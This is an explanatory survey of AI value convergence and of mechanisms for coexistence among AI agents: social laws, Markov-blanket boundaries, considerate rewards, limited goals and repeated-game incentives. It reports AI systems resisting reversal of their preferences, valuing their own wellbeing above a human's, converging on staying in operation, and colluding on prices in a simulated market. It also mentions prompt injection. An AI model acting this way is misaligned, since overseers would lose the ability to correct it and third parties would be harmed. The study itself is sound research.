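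Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims only that intelligent agents with strange goals are logically possible. If so, intelligence does not guarantee good values, but this is little evidence of what goals the AIs that companies build will have. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He also argues that an intelligence without such values couldn't tell which of an action's many possible effects were worth considering, and would get stuck calculating them all.

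This is a good reason to expect language models to be familiar with human values, but a weaker reason to expect them to agree, since human writing records the values of people who fought each other. Heylighen also thinks that language models have no goals of their own and get their goals from users' prompts. If so, agents with identical training could still become rivals, like the two copies that worked for different firms.

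Further reflection may not bring agents' values closer together, because an agent usually has a reason to protect the goals it already has. An AI that wants paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent that might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. But that agent changes its values to gain something from others, and it need not have learned anything about ethics.

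Agents with different final goals may still converge on means, because some things, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. It can make peace harder, since a machine that counts sand and one that calculates digits of pi would both have a use for the same batch of chips.

### Convergence as an optional axiom

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think that much of the work on AI alignment relies on an unacknowledged assumption, which they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*. The assumption is that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, will arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

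Leibo and colleagues compare rational convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. In Euclid's geometry, there is exactly one line through a given point that never meets a given line. Mathematicians found that they could instead assume there were no such lines, which gives a geometry like that of a sphere, or many, which gives hyperbolic geometry. Both are as consistent as Euclid's. Leibo and colleagues suspect that one can similarly give up rational convergence and keep the rest of AI safety and ethics.

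The comparison is helpful up to a point. Mathematicians proved that the parallel axiom was independent of the others, whereas Leibo and colleagues offer only a suspicion. And just as a surveyor can't choose whether the Earth is flat, a designer can't choose whether reasoners converge. That is a fact about the reasoners, and Leibo and colleagues agree that people should study it empirically. But a designer can choose whether to rely on convergence. An arrangement built for permanent disagreement can still work if the agents come to agree, but one that depends on agreement fails if they don't. So even someone who thinks convergence fairly likely has a good reason to follow Leibo and colleagues in looking for peace in norms and institutions.

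Leibo and colleagues also have evidence that people go on disagreeing. Some disputes seem to persist even when people have education, information, time to think and freedom from domination. Christians believe each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. Some societies think it is fair to divide things equally, while others think shares should depend on need, effort or rank. They accept that better information and discussion might settle some disagreements, but doubt this would settle those between different ways of life.

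This evidence tells us little, at least directly, about ideal conditions. Even the best-educated person has only a few decades to think, a human brain, and friends whose good opinion matters. People disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves, but nobody concludes that ideal astronomers would have done the same. Part of the evidence also comes from research on motivated reasoning, the habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already likes, which is one of the distortions that ideal conditions are supposed to remove.

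The evidence is more relevant to AI systems that fall short of the ideal, as all of them will for some time. If ordinary gains in education and information had steadily reduced moral disagreement, we could expect smarter machines to continue the trend. If they haven't, a defender of convergence has to argue that it only appears much closer to the ideal, in which case it will be of little use to the agents companies deploy next year.

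Leibo and colleagues also argue that communities differ about what makes an argument good. Some trust experiments, others logical proof, sacred texts or the judgment of elders. This argument applies even under ideal conditions, because people who disagree about what makes a good reasoner would have different ideals for an AI to approach. A realist could answer that some of those standards are better than others, but the two sides would need a shared standard to settle that dispute, and they may not have one.

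### What careful reflection leaves open

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would end up with the same values even under near-ideal conditions, where AI advisers could simulate millions of years of reflection for each person.

People with different values agree today partly because they can do so little to act on them. Those who think only pleasure matters and those who think getting what you want matters both favour curing diseases, since good health helps with either. With far more advanced technology, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which there is hardly anything left to want, and the second group would see that as a loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but even a small difference in direction puts them far apart after a hundred miles.

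Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Similar pressure from regulators or customers could make AI systems more alike, but their agreement would then depend on who held power over them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence on good values is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If moral realism is true, the correct morality may seem so strange that many people won't want to follow it. If believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it, people could refuse to learn moral truths that would require too much sacrifice. If moral beliefs don't always motivate, people could learn the truth and act as they did before.

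If moral realism is false, nothing guarantees that different starting points will lead to the same values. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest and what kinds of brain or computer could best produce them. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for instance about how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple principles.

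*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* (Duettmann, 2023) gives an example of a choice that reflection leaves open. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, but most would not push someone in front of it to save the same five. Some psychologists think the difference comes from an aversion to close-up violence that evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Someone who accepts this explanation can dismiss the aversion as a bias or keep it as a value, and two careful thinkers could choose differently. Duettmann therefore suggests that developers align AIs with more coherent versions of individual people's moralities instead of hoping for a universal one.

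These arguments allow for a good deal of agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity will reach a future nearly as good as possible, and by that standard even small differences in values could waste most of the future's potential value. Purchasing agents that only need to stop sabotaging each other can coexist with much larger differences. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial convergence followed by trade. For example, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, while utilitarians took the other galaxies within reach.

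### How long agreement could take

Even if values would converge eventually, they could do so too late to be useful, as one can see from work on a simpler problem, agreement about facts. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability if they started from the same prior probabilities. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, later showed that such agents can come close to agreement quickly. The number of messages they need depends on how close they want to get and how sure they want to be, but not on how complicated the subject is.

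Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption that the agents start with the same probabilities. *N* agents have to agree about *M* objectives, one for each task. An objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1, and each agent estimates the score it should expect. They succeed if their estimates end up within *ε* of each other on every task, with a probability of failure of at most *δ*. Nayebi proves that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power can do this with a number of messages of the order of

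*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷ / (*ε*²*δ*²),

where *D* is the number of possible states in the largest task.

But *D* can be enormous. A task that depends on 40 yes-or-no facts has 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no method of exchanging messages removes this difficulty when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. Agents with limited computing power and noisy communication face further exponential delays.

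These results describe hard cases, and agents with a lot of common background might do far better. The results also don't directly apply to disagreements over ultimate values, because Nayebi's agents all have the same objectives and differ only in what they expect, like the two purchasing agents that cared equally about every patient but disagreed about which firm's chips would help more. If moral truths are simple, agents might settle ethics faster than questions like the one about chips. But anyone who says that ideal reasoners would agree "with enough time" should also say how much, since agents that share a planet have to act in the meantime.

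### Why models come to prefer similar things

Experiments on current language models offer some evidence on whether values converge. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models make many choices between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and compared the functions. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar preferences, even when they came from different model families.

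Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train their large models on much the same text. Two models can acquire the same preference from the same web pages whether or not the preference is a good one, so their agreement doesn't by itself show that smarter models are closing in on the moral truth.

The preferences that the models share support this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues also measured preferences about 150 US policy proposals and found that most models clustered towards the political left. If similarity between models were a sign of moral truth, this clustering would be evidence that one side of American politics is right. Some of the models' other preferences would embarrass people of any party. GPT-4o, for example, implicitly valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

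The evidence for moral discovery would be stronger if models trained on separate bodies of text arrived at the same values. It would also be stronger if capable models departed from their training data in the same direction and could explain why.

*How AI Systems Think About Education (2026)* builds on this research and emphasises another finding from it, that larger models' preferences are more coherent, meaning that a single utility function fits them better. Two perfectly coherent agents can still want opposite things, and their coherence may make the conflict harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models placed a lower value on futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. If such preferences guide what later models do, any differences that remain between them may be harder to remove through reflection.

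Similar values that come from shared training data could help AI systems coexist even if those values aren't true. But the similarity lasts only as long as developers keep using similar data and later training doesn't make the models' values diverge.

### Similar skill, different willingness to cooperate

Models do differ widely in an important respect, their willingness to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, recording 826,990 decisions across 51,906 trials. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, a model saw the rules, the number of rounds and both players' previous moves. The moves had neutral names such as J and F, so the model couldn't choose a move because it was called "cooperate". Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only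 one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

The models were about equally skilled. On a scale from 0 to 1, their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the average. Their scores for strategic depth, which includes anticipating how others will reason, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 11% of the average.

The models' willingness to cooperate ranged from 1.5% of decisions for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5% of decisions, though its two smaller Haiku models did so in only about 40%. Other developers' models varied more. OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so an agent that knew only its partner's developer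 would often have little idea how cooperative the partner would be. The more cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining over how to divide a sum, so cooperation seems to be separate from a general willingness to give way.

Over time, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose among Google's Gemini Flash models, from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 28.5% for version 2.5 and 56.8% for version 3. The fall did not extend to all of OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Still, a firm that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have got an agent that cooperated about one eighth as often.

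The models also differed in how they responded to their partners:

| | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

The overall rates are not quite comparable. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, play one another as well as simple programs with fixed strategies. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed programs, with one trial for each pairing and game. Because Opus 4.6 mostly copied its partner's last move, its overall rate depends heavily on how often its partners cooperated. Responses to a cooperative partner are a better comparison, and the gap there is just as striking, at 92.8% against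 2.1%. One model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2%) than after it cooperated (14.3%), so a rival could gain by defecting against it.

The last round, round ten, is revealing because nobody can punish a defection afterwards, so a player who cares only about points should defect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases up to round nine and then never in round ten. Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round one and did so in 56.9% of cases in round ten. Part of that decline may come from programs that defected against Opus, since it nearly always defected in return.

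Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models cooperate only as long as a good reputation is useful. The Claude models' written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But the experiment can't rule out that they simply didn't work backwards from the end of the game. The difference matters to a partner because a record of nine friendly rounds would look much the same in both cases.

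To explain the overall pattern, Affonso proposes that models learn strategic skill from the mathematics and logic in their common training text, while each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are. Affonso observed finished models and didn't vary their training, so this remains a plausible guess. The explanation is consistent with the growing similarity between models that Mazeika and colleagues found, because they asked about outcomes in the world, while Affonso watched moves in games. Two models could agree about which outcomes are best and still differ in whether they trust a partner or try to maximise points.

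## What restraint would forbid

An agent that can't rely on another agent's values might still rely on it not to do certain things, but both have to know what those things are. Placing phantom orders and sabotaging servers are easy cases, but a good rule would also cover actions nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose two companies rent space in one warehouse, and each has a robot that fetches boxes. The robots share the aisles and a single charging point. Or suppose two AI firms run data centres on the same power grid. Each firm has an AI that schedules its computing and seeks to draw 60 megawatts, but the grid can spare only 100 in total. If they draw more, the nearby town loses power. Researchers have proposed at least four kinds of restraint that could apply in these cases: fixed rules of conduct, respect for boundaries, consideration for others, and limits on what an agent wants.

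### Traffic laws for robots

In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford aimed to fill a planned building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Nobody would control them all, and the robots could hardly stop to negotiate whenever two of them met. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) suggested that the programmers agree in advance on *social laws*, rules such as keeping to the right. Each programmer gives up some options and can rely on the others to do the same.

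In one model, robots move one square at a time on an *n* by *n* grid and collide if they land on the same square. A law banning all movement would prevent collisions, but no robot would get anywhere. A slightly better law would make every robot follow one winding route through the whole grid. The robots wouldn't need sensors, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot might have to travel 9,999 squares to reach the square just behind it.

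If the robots can sense their immediate neighbours, the designers can do much better with a network of one-way streets. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. Robots may turn only a few times before they leave the streets, and they follow a fixed procedure inside each block. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents all collisions and that, if the grid is large and the robots are few, a trip that would take a lone robot *t* steps takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. A trip of *n* steps could therefore take about three times as long, but each robot still chooses where to go. In the warehouse, one-way aisles and a queue for the charging point would probably be enough.

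In the general definition, a constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*), where *a* is an action and *φ* describes the situations in which the law forbids it. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. For the data centres, *a* might be "draw more than 50 megawatts" and *φ* might be "demand on the grid is near its limit".

The designers judge a law by first listing the situations an agent may need to reach or start from, which they call *focal states*. "The training run is finished" could be one. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. For example, a 50-megawatt cap ensures that each data centre can get 50 megawatts. Lowering the cap to 10 megawatts would make the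 supply even safer, but might leave both centres unable to finish their training runs.

Finding a useful law can be very hard. Suppose robots can safely drive east along an aisle only if the law bans driving west there, and vice versa. Every delivery has a few possible routes, and each route needs its own bans. The designers have to choose bans that leave at least one route open for every delivery. With thirty either-or choices, there are about a billion possible laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so a proposed law can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state divides into a small number of parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

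Designers have to solve the problem only once, so they may not mind if it takes a while. But the agents' abilities and aims will change afterwards. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore look for the useful law that constrains agents least, to leave them the most room to adapt.

The model assumes that every agent obeys, though Tennenholtz (1998) points out that agents from different designers might find it irrational to follow some laws. Even if they all obey, a useful law protects only the goals that somebody listed. If the focal states describe the two data centres but not the town, a law could count as useful even if the town lost power every evening.

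### Boundaries

Nobody can write a specific rule for every situation that AI systems will meet. A more general rule would forbid agents to interfere with what belongs to another agent. Andrew Critch (2023) has tried to make this precise by defining a boundary as the approximate causal separation of two regions, which may be physical or abstract. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the firewall around a computer network and a national border.

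*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world into four parts. For a warehouse robot, the inside is its memory and software. The passive boundary, through which the world affects the robot, is its cameras and radio receiver. The active boundary, through which the robot affects the world, is its wheels and arm. The environment is everything else, including any other robot.

The active and passive boundaries together form an approximate *Markov blanket*, a term from statistics for a layer that screens one thing off from another. If you know everything about the robot's inside and its boundary at this moment, then finding out what the other robot is doing tells you nothing more about what the first robot's software will do next. Any influence from outside has to reach the sensors first. Critch measures how far this fails, from one moment to the next, by the *infiltration*

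I(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*).

*V* is the robot's inside, *A* and *P* are its active and passive boundaries, *E* is the environment, and a prime marks the next moment. The formula gives how many bits knowing the environment would add to a prediction of the robot's inside and actions, for someone who already knew everything about the robot. If a rival firm hacks into the robot's memory and sends it to one of four aisles at random, the infiltration is two bits. If the rival puts up a sign that the aisle is closed, the infiltration is zero, because the robot sees the sign through its camera and decides for itself what to do.

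But the sign may be deceptive. Prompt injection also works through a channel that the victim has left open, so this formula doesn't detect it. In a comment on Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a reader objects that knowing attackers can only get in through the front door doesn't help much, and suspects that a person surrounded by a superintelligence might have to take in no information at all for a very long time to be safe. Someone could add a rule against manipulation, but it would have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and information flows in the same direction in both.

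Some boundary crossings are harmless because the other party agrees to them. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey's own decision-making keeps working and leads Bailey to open up. In the same way, one warehouse robot could let the other update its map.

Critch suspects that respect for boundaries has a special status among preferences. Agents with very different values could all measure information and causation, so they might agree more easily about boundaries than about art or justice, assuming they share enough concepts to identify the same boundaries. Critch calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to be found.

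It isn't obvious how an AI would find the boundaries. A robot moves around, so no fixed set of places can be its Markov blanket. A commenter on Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) thinks that agents' boundaries basically are Markov blankets, but grants that an observer has to know where the agent is before identifying its blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues criticize researchers for confusing a blanket in a statistical model with a physical edge in the world. If this criticism is right, two AIs with different models of the warehouse might draw different blankets around the same robot. Even a rock has a fairly clear boundary, as *Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets* notes, so Critch's definition of a living system also requires it to make decisions that maintain its boundary.

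### Could boundaries be enough to survive?

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, hopes that a few rules about boundaries could secure humanity's survival without anyone having to teach an AI all of human ethics. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (Lakin, 2023) collects davidad's statements of the idea. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of something that works.) Davidad's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that people could write an understandable list of features of possible futures, such as how badly something violates people's boundaries, for which keeping every feature close to zero would be feasible and would make survival very likely.

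In 2022 davidad proposed a "night watchman", a single very powerful AI that would guarantee everyone a basic level of security and do nothing else. It would score the world by its worst-off citizen, counting violations of that citizen's boundaries and any shortfall in access to basic natural resources. If three citizens scored 0, 0 and −5, the world would score −5, and doing more for the first two would not raise that score. Everyone could then have an AI with whatever values they liked, because the watchman would stop the AIs from going to war. davidad acknowledges that the proposal depends on the watchman never failing.

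"Close to zero" can't mean exactly zero, because every action has some small effect on others. A robot's motor causes faint interference in the other robot's circuits, and a data centre slightly changes the voltage in its neighbours' homes. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue between Lakin and davidad, asks whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath violates other people's boundaries, and how much alcohol one could give someone before that became a violation. Somebody has to set a threshold, and Critch's formula doesn't supply one, because bits are a poor measure of harm. Flipping the other robot's off switch takes at most one bit, while harmless electrical noise could leak thousands.

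A rule about boundaries is also hard to apply to the power grid. It would forbid each firm to hack into the other's servers, but the firms mainly disagree about who should get the power, which has no natural boundary. The same commenter points out that property rights depend on local laws and customs, which vary widely. So someone has to decide each firm's share before the watchman can protect it.

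A rule against interference doesn't require AI systems to help each other. If a warehouse robot stops in an aisle with a flat battery, another robot can drive round it without breaking the rule, even if it is carrying a spare. davidad accepts that an AI that guarded boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably wouldn't save them from cancer, since a tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary. An overzealous AI might even prevent surgery, so davidad would like rules for consent but doesn't yet see how to formalise them.

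In the dialogue with Lakin, davidad agrees that protecting boundaries wouldn't be enough for safety. The AI would also need a short list of other requirements, such as clean air and water. These additions are sensible, but they concern what people are owed, and agents with different ideas of fairness might disagree about how many megawatts the town is owed. The hypothesis therefore requires more ethics than the word "boundary" suggests, though still far less than all of human values.

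### Consideration for others

Another approach is to make an agent care about how it leaves things for everyone else. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a student kitchen. A considerate robot cleans up after cooking, leaves some milk for others, and keeps allergens away from the food of students who can't eat them.

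The method changes the reward from which the agent learns. Until its task is over, the agent gets only *α*₁*r*₁, where *r*₁ is its ordinary reward. On the last step it gets

*α*₁*r*₁ + *γα*₂*F*.

*F* measures how well the others can expect to do from then on, and *γ* is a discount for delay. The numbers *α*₁ and *α*₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call *caring coefficients*, set how much the agent cares about its own task and about the others.

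Suppose a warehouse robot scores 10 if it leaves a pallet in the aisle and 8 if it takes the time to put the pallet away. A second robot can expect to score 6 if the aisle is clear and 1 if it isn't. With *α*₁ and *γ* both set to 1, putting the pallet away is worth 8 + 6*α*₂ to the first robot and leaving it is worth 10 + *α*₂. The first robot therefore puts the pallet away if *α*₂ is more than 0.4.

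An agent usually won't know exactly what the others need, so Alamdari and colleagues give it several possible value functions, each with a probability. A value function *V* says how well another agent can expect to do from any given state. *F* could be the average of these values or the worst of them. A third possibility is

*F* = Σ P(*V*) × min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)),

where *s*₀ is the state in which the agent found things and *s*′ is the state in which it leaves them. The agent loses reward if it makes others worse off, but gains none for making them better off. This is the closest of the three to mutual restraint, and it permits neglect just as a rule about boundaries does. If the pallet was already in the aisle when the robot arrived, the robot has no reason to move it. If *F* were the average, it would have a reason to tidy up after others.

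A very considerate agent may start to interfere with others. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, three agents are walking to an exit and lose a point for every step. One of them, Alice, also loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. An AI agent that doesn't care about Alice takes the short cut through her garden. With a caring coefficient of 1 for Alice, it walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because it would count Bob trampling the flowers as a loss of 200. The fence forces Bob to take the long way.

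In another version, the agent tries to preserve what others can do, without having to know how much they would gain from it. *F* is now the probability that another agent can start whatever it tries to do next. Suppose one data centre is equally likely to try to start any of four jobs, and a second data centre's demand leaves too little power for three of them. *F* then falls from 1 to 0.25. The agent can also weight each job by its value, so that shutting off a hospital's ventilators counts for more than delaying someone's video.

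This works better for a robot that finishes a job and leaves than for a data centre that runs all year. The reward counts others' prospects only at the end, so a blackout halfway through doesn't reduce the agent's reward if everyone has recovered by then. Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent may even avoid finishing to delay the penalty, though they prove that it will finish under some conditions.

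The reward also has the same problem with units as Harsanyi's weighted sum, so anyone who can exaggerate their needs will get more consideration. An agent that gives weight to others' welfare already shares some of their values, like the purchasing agents who escaped their dilemma by caring enough about each other's firms. So consideration is partly a form of value convergence, although the agents can still disagree about nearly everything else.

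### Wanting less

One could also restrain an agent by limiting its goals. A goal is *scope-sensitive* if more is always better, however much the agent already has. Examples include making as many paperclips as possible, maximising profit, and spreading one's values across the galaxy. Curing a particular disease is not scope-sensitive, because the task can be completed. Under this proposal, nobody would build very capable agents that pursue scope-sensitive goals, whether as ends in themselves or as means to something else.

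The main argument for restraint is that it would reduce the danger from obedient AIs as well as disobedient ones. An AI that perfectly served one person's unlimited ambition could impose that person's values on everyone. If no AI had much to gain from controlling the whole world, several sets of values would be more likely to coexist.

Limited goals give agents fewer reasons to fight, but they don't rule out any particular way of fighting. A robot whose goal is to deliver 40 boxes by five o'clock has no reason to get in another robot's way once it has delivered them. But at ten to five, with 39 delivered, it might still push the other robot aside. An agent might also keep gathering resources to make success a little more certain. For example, a data centre that only needs to finish one training run could still take all the power it can get in case something goes wrong.

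It is also hard to say which goals are limited. "Write a plan for maximising profit" and "carry out this plan" both sound like limited tasks, but two agents that each did one of them could together do what the proposal forbids a single agent to do.

Supporters of restraint anticipate the objection that restrained systems won't be competitive. They don't deny that restraint is a disadvantage, but they ask whether it is a greater one than making an AI share its operator's goals. They also concede that holding off a single unrestrained rival would probably take more restrained systems than aligned ones.

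### Tolerating other people's paperclips

Political liberalism has long dealt with a similar problem among humans. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) writes that people discussing AI risk tend to forget this. Clippy is a hypothetical AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith separates two reasons to fear it. It might kill people and take what is theirs, or it might gain control of the future and fill it with worthless things.

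To distinguish these, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on making paperclips, which they stack in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music. Carlsmith uses the term *meddling preferences* for preferences about what others do in a space that is properly theirs. If one firm's AI wants to cut off the other firm's 50 megawatts because it thinks they are wasted on advertising jingles, that is a meddling preference.

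Niceness, in Carlsmith's sense, goes beyond leaving others alone. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and helps them on their own terms when doing so takes little effort. The robot with a spare battery would stop to help the one whose battery had run flat. A nice agent doesn't have to adopt the other's values, and it can still compete within the rules.

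Carlsmith argues that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for force, the more we invite either violence or uniformity. Carlsmith also thinks that if AIs with very different values already live among us, and their interests matter morally, they should probably have some say in how things go.

Liberal norms aren't neutral. They forbid people to torture their children, even at home, and Carlsmith would extend this protection to digital minds on a home computer. An agent that saw nothing wrong with cruelty would have no reason of its own to accept that limit, so agents must either share some values or obey a rule whose point they don't see. Carlsmith also admits that philosophers have never settled when something becomes someone's property, or whether one may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers.

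A world could follow such norms and still turn out badly. In a later version of the story, the paperclip lovers work harder than everyone else and grow richer by fair means, without taking anyone's home or life, until most of the galaxies within reach are due to become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder or theft that doesn't justify the same use of force. People whose first concern is to survive alongside AI may find that risk acceptable, but it won't satisfy anyone who hopes that peaceful coexistence will also produce a good future.

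Duettmann wants developers to align AIs with individual people's moralities, and pictures many such AIs separated by digital boundaries. They could send requests across these boundaries, and the receiver could refuse. Duettmann suggests using *object-capability programming*, in which a program can use something only if it holds a kind of key to it. One warehouse robot could ask the other to move, but it would have no key to the other's wheels. Each data centre could hold keys to 50 megawatts and offer to buy more. This would avoid having to detect boundaries in the physical world, though someone would still have to hand out the first keys.

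The AIs would watch one another and make up for differences in power. Duettmann argues that an AI's desire for more resources is no problem if it can get them only through voluntary cooperation, and that AIs might gain from trading with humans who have different strengths. Voluntary deals usually make someone better off and nobody worse off.

That is plausible for the parties to a deal, but outsiders can still lose. The AI sellers in Anthropic's simulated market voluntarily agreed to fix their prices. The two data centres could likewise agree to buy up spare power together and sell it to the town at a higher price, without crossing each other's boundaries. Duettmann recognises the danger of collusion and suggests making the AIs as decentralised and as different in their goals as possible, but asks whether this would make deception worse. Duettmann also leaves open how to scale this kind of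 programming up to advanced AI.

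## Why an agent with its own goals would keep to restraint

A list of forbidden actions doesn't give an agent a reason to obey it. The two purchasing agents could escape their dilemma by caring enough about each other's firms, but suppose that neither cares at all. As before, each gets 2 if both order honestly and 1 if both pad their orders. If only one pads, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Taking turns doesn't help agents with their own goals to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who would each benefit from the other's help. A farmer who has already had help gets a payoff of 3 by staying at home the next day and only 2 by returning the favour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

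Promises don't keep agents to restraint if there is no penalty for breaking them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that defection still dominates when the players can talk beforehand or when a third party recommends moves to them. They study four mechanisms that change the incentives: repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediation.

### Meeting again

Suppose that after each round the agents have a probability *δ* of meeting again. Both follow the same rule, which is to order honestly until someone pads an order and to pad every order from then on. If both keep to the rule, each can expect a total of

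2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2 / (1 − *δ*).

An agent that pads its order now gets 3 this time and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*). Honesty does at least as well if

2 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least one half. Padding gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, so honesty does at least as well if the agents expect, on average, at least one more round. When the chance of another round is 0.8, honesty earns a total of 10 and padding earns 7.

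The threat is believable because an agent loses nothing by carrying it out. Once the other agent is padding every order, padding is the best reply. Game theorists call a set of strategies *subgame perfect* if it is an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points after someone has broken the rule.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, though, because a clerical error that looks like a padded order would end cooperation for good. *Tit-for-tat*, a milder strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It did well in political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. With these payoffs, it also sustains cooperation only if *δ* is at least one half, since an agent that cheats once and then makes amends gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 twice. But two tit-for-tat players handle errors badly too. After one mistaken defection, they take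 turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 each per round.

All this assumes that no player knows which round is the last. If they do know, then in theory they have reason to defect in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people cooperate in long games of known length almost as much as in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

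A little doubt about the other player can make this rational. Suppose A and B play ten rounds, and A thinks B will either defect in every round or cooperate until A defects. If A cooperates for as long as B does and defects in the last round, it earns 21 against the cooperative type and 9 against the defector. If A defects throughout, it earns 12 against the cooperative type and 10 against the defector. A should start by cooperating if it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that B is the cooperative type.

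### Partners who change

Even an agent that never deals with the same rival twice has a reason to show restraint if its later partners can see its record and punish it for what it did to others. The calculation is similar to the one for repeated play, but *δ* is now the chance that the agent will play again with any partner.

If the record shows only that A padded an order last week, A's next partner can't tell whether A cheated an honest firm or was punishing a cheat. An agent that punishes cheats then damages its own reputation, so it may prefer to let them off. Agents that always cooperate, even with known cheats, are called *second-order free riders* because they leave punishment to others.

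A rule called *standing* deals with this. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. To apply the rule, an agent has to know whom its partner has played, whom those players had played, and so on back to the beginning. Tewolde and colleagues show that cooperation can still be an equilibrium when the record covers only a partner's own games, but it may then depend on threats that agents would rather not carry out.

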